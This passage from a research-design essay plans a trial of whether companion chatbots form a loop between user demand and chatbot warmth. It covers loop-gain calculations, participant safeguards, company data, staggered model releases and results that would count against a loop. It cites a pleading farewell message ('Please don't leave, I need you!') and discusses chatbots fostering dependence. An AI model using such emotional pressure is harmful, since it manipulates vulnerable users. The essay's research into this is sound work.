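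Suppose these tests show that each extra point of demand raises warmth by 0.5 points. In the trial, each extra point of warmth raises the next week's demand by 0.2 points (k), and half of any extra demand carries over from one week to the next. The loop gain is then 0.2 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, and the effect of a lasting rise in a user's underlying need would end up a quarter larger than without the loop. If the data allowed k to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the gain would have the same range.

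The calculation works only if both experiments use the same scales for demand and warmth and the same time period. It can also miss a strong loop in a minority of users, because the people most affected by warmth may also be the ones who draw the most warmth from the chatbot. Researchers can check the calculation against the responsive group. If that group's demand grows faster than the calculated gain implies, being able to get warmth by asking may itself increase demand.

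### Protecting participants

A trial that might make people dependent needs safeguards. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, monitored their welfare, and explained the research to them at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. Over twelve weeks of unrestricted use, researchers should also watch for lost sleep, withdrawal from friends and repeated failures to cut down. Anyone who crossed a preset limit would move to the steady chatbot and speak to a clinician. An independent board could stop the trial if serious problems became more common in the responsive group.

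These rules would remove the people in whom a loop was strongest, so the analysis should count crossing the limit as an outcome, not as missing data. Similarly, Liao and colleagues do not randomise at moments when a treatment would be unethical. A chatbot should follow a fixed safety procedure whenever a user is in crisis, so the trial could not show how warmth affects demand at such times.

Screening creates a larger gap, because researchers would probably have to exclude people with recent psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and perhaps those who were severely lonely. If a loop affects mainly these people, the trial could miss it even if its results were accurate for the participants. A partial solution is to recruit people who already use a responsive companion heavily and randomly assign some to switch gradually to a steadier version. Nobody would receive more intensity than before, although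 losing a familiar companion could cause distress.

All participants should know the end date from the start, and the chatbot's farewell should be kind without pleading. De Freitas and colleagues tested one pleading message on volunteers: "Please don't leave, I need you!" The farewell should not be cold either. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

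### Company data and staggered releases

Academic researchers could run the trial with an open model, but their participants would know they were in a study and might not use the chatbot the way they use their own. A company could test the products people already use. Independent researchers would need each consenting user's assigned version, dates of visits, and weekly scores for demand and warmth, along with the classifiers' instructions and a record of every model update. They would need the text of only some conversations, which users would volunteer so that people could check the scores.

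An easier alternative is to stagger the release of a new model. A company could give a warmer model to another randomly chosen tenth of its users each week for ten weeks. Users still waiting would show how demand was changing without it. The same method works for withdrawals. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu for randomly chosen users first, researchers could have compared what those users sought with what the remaining users sought over the same weeks.

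A staggered release mainly shows how user demand responds to the model. To test the whole loop, the company would have to release a model that differed in how strongly it responded to demand, but new models usually differ in many other ways. If the new model is also more accurate, people may return for better answers. Users still waiting may hear about the new model and become impatient, and the comparison ends once everyone has it. A staggered change to the personality settings alone, with the underlying model unchanged, would be much easier to interpret.

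### Results that would count against a loop

The clearest evidence against a loop would be extra demand fading as quickly with the responsive chatbot as with the other two. A k of zero or below would also count against one, since warmth would then leave later demand unchanged or reduce it. Scripted tests showing that a commercial chatbot is equally warm to calm and needy users would count against a loop too, but only for the chatbot tested.

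If people in the responsive and steady groups chose the same styles, visited equally often and were equally likely to show a steep rise in demand, that would suggest a stable taste for warmth. Equal average demand in the responsive and matched groups would be much weaker evidence of this, because the two-equation model predicts equal averages when people are equally susceptible.

Because no trial can show that the gain is exactly zero, researchers should decide in advance the smallest gain that would matter, such as 0.25, which would amplify a lasting rise in need by a third. If the whole confidence interval fell below that value, they could rule out a loop of practical importance for the average participant. They would need a separate limit for the share of people whose demand rises steeply.
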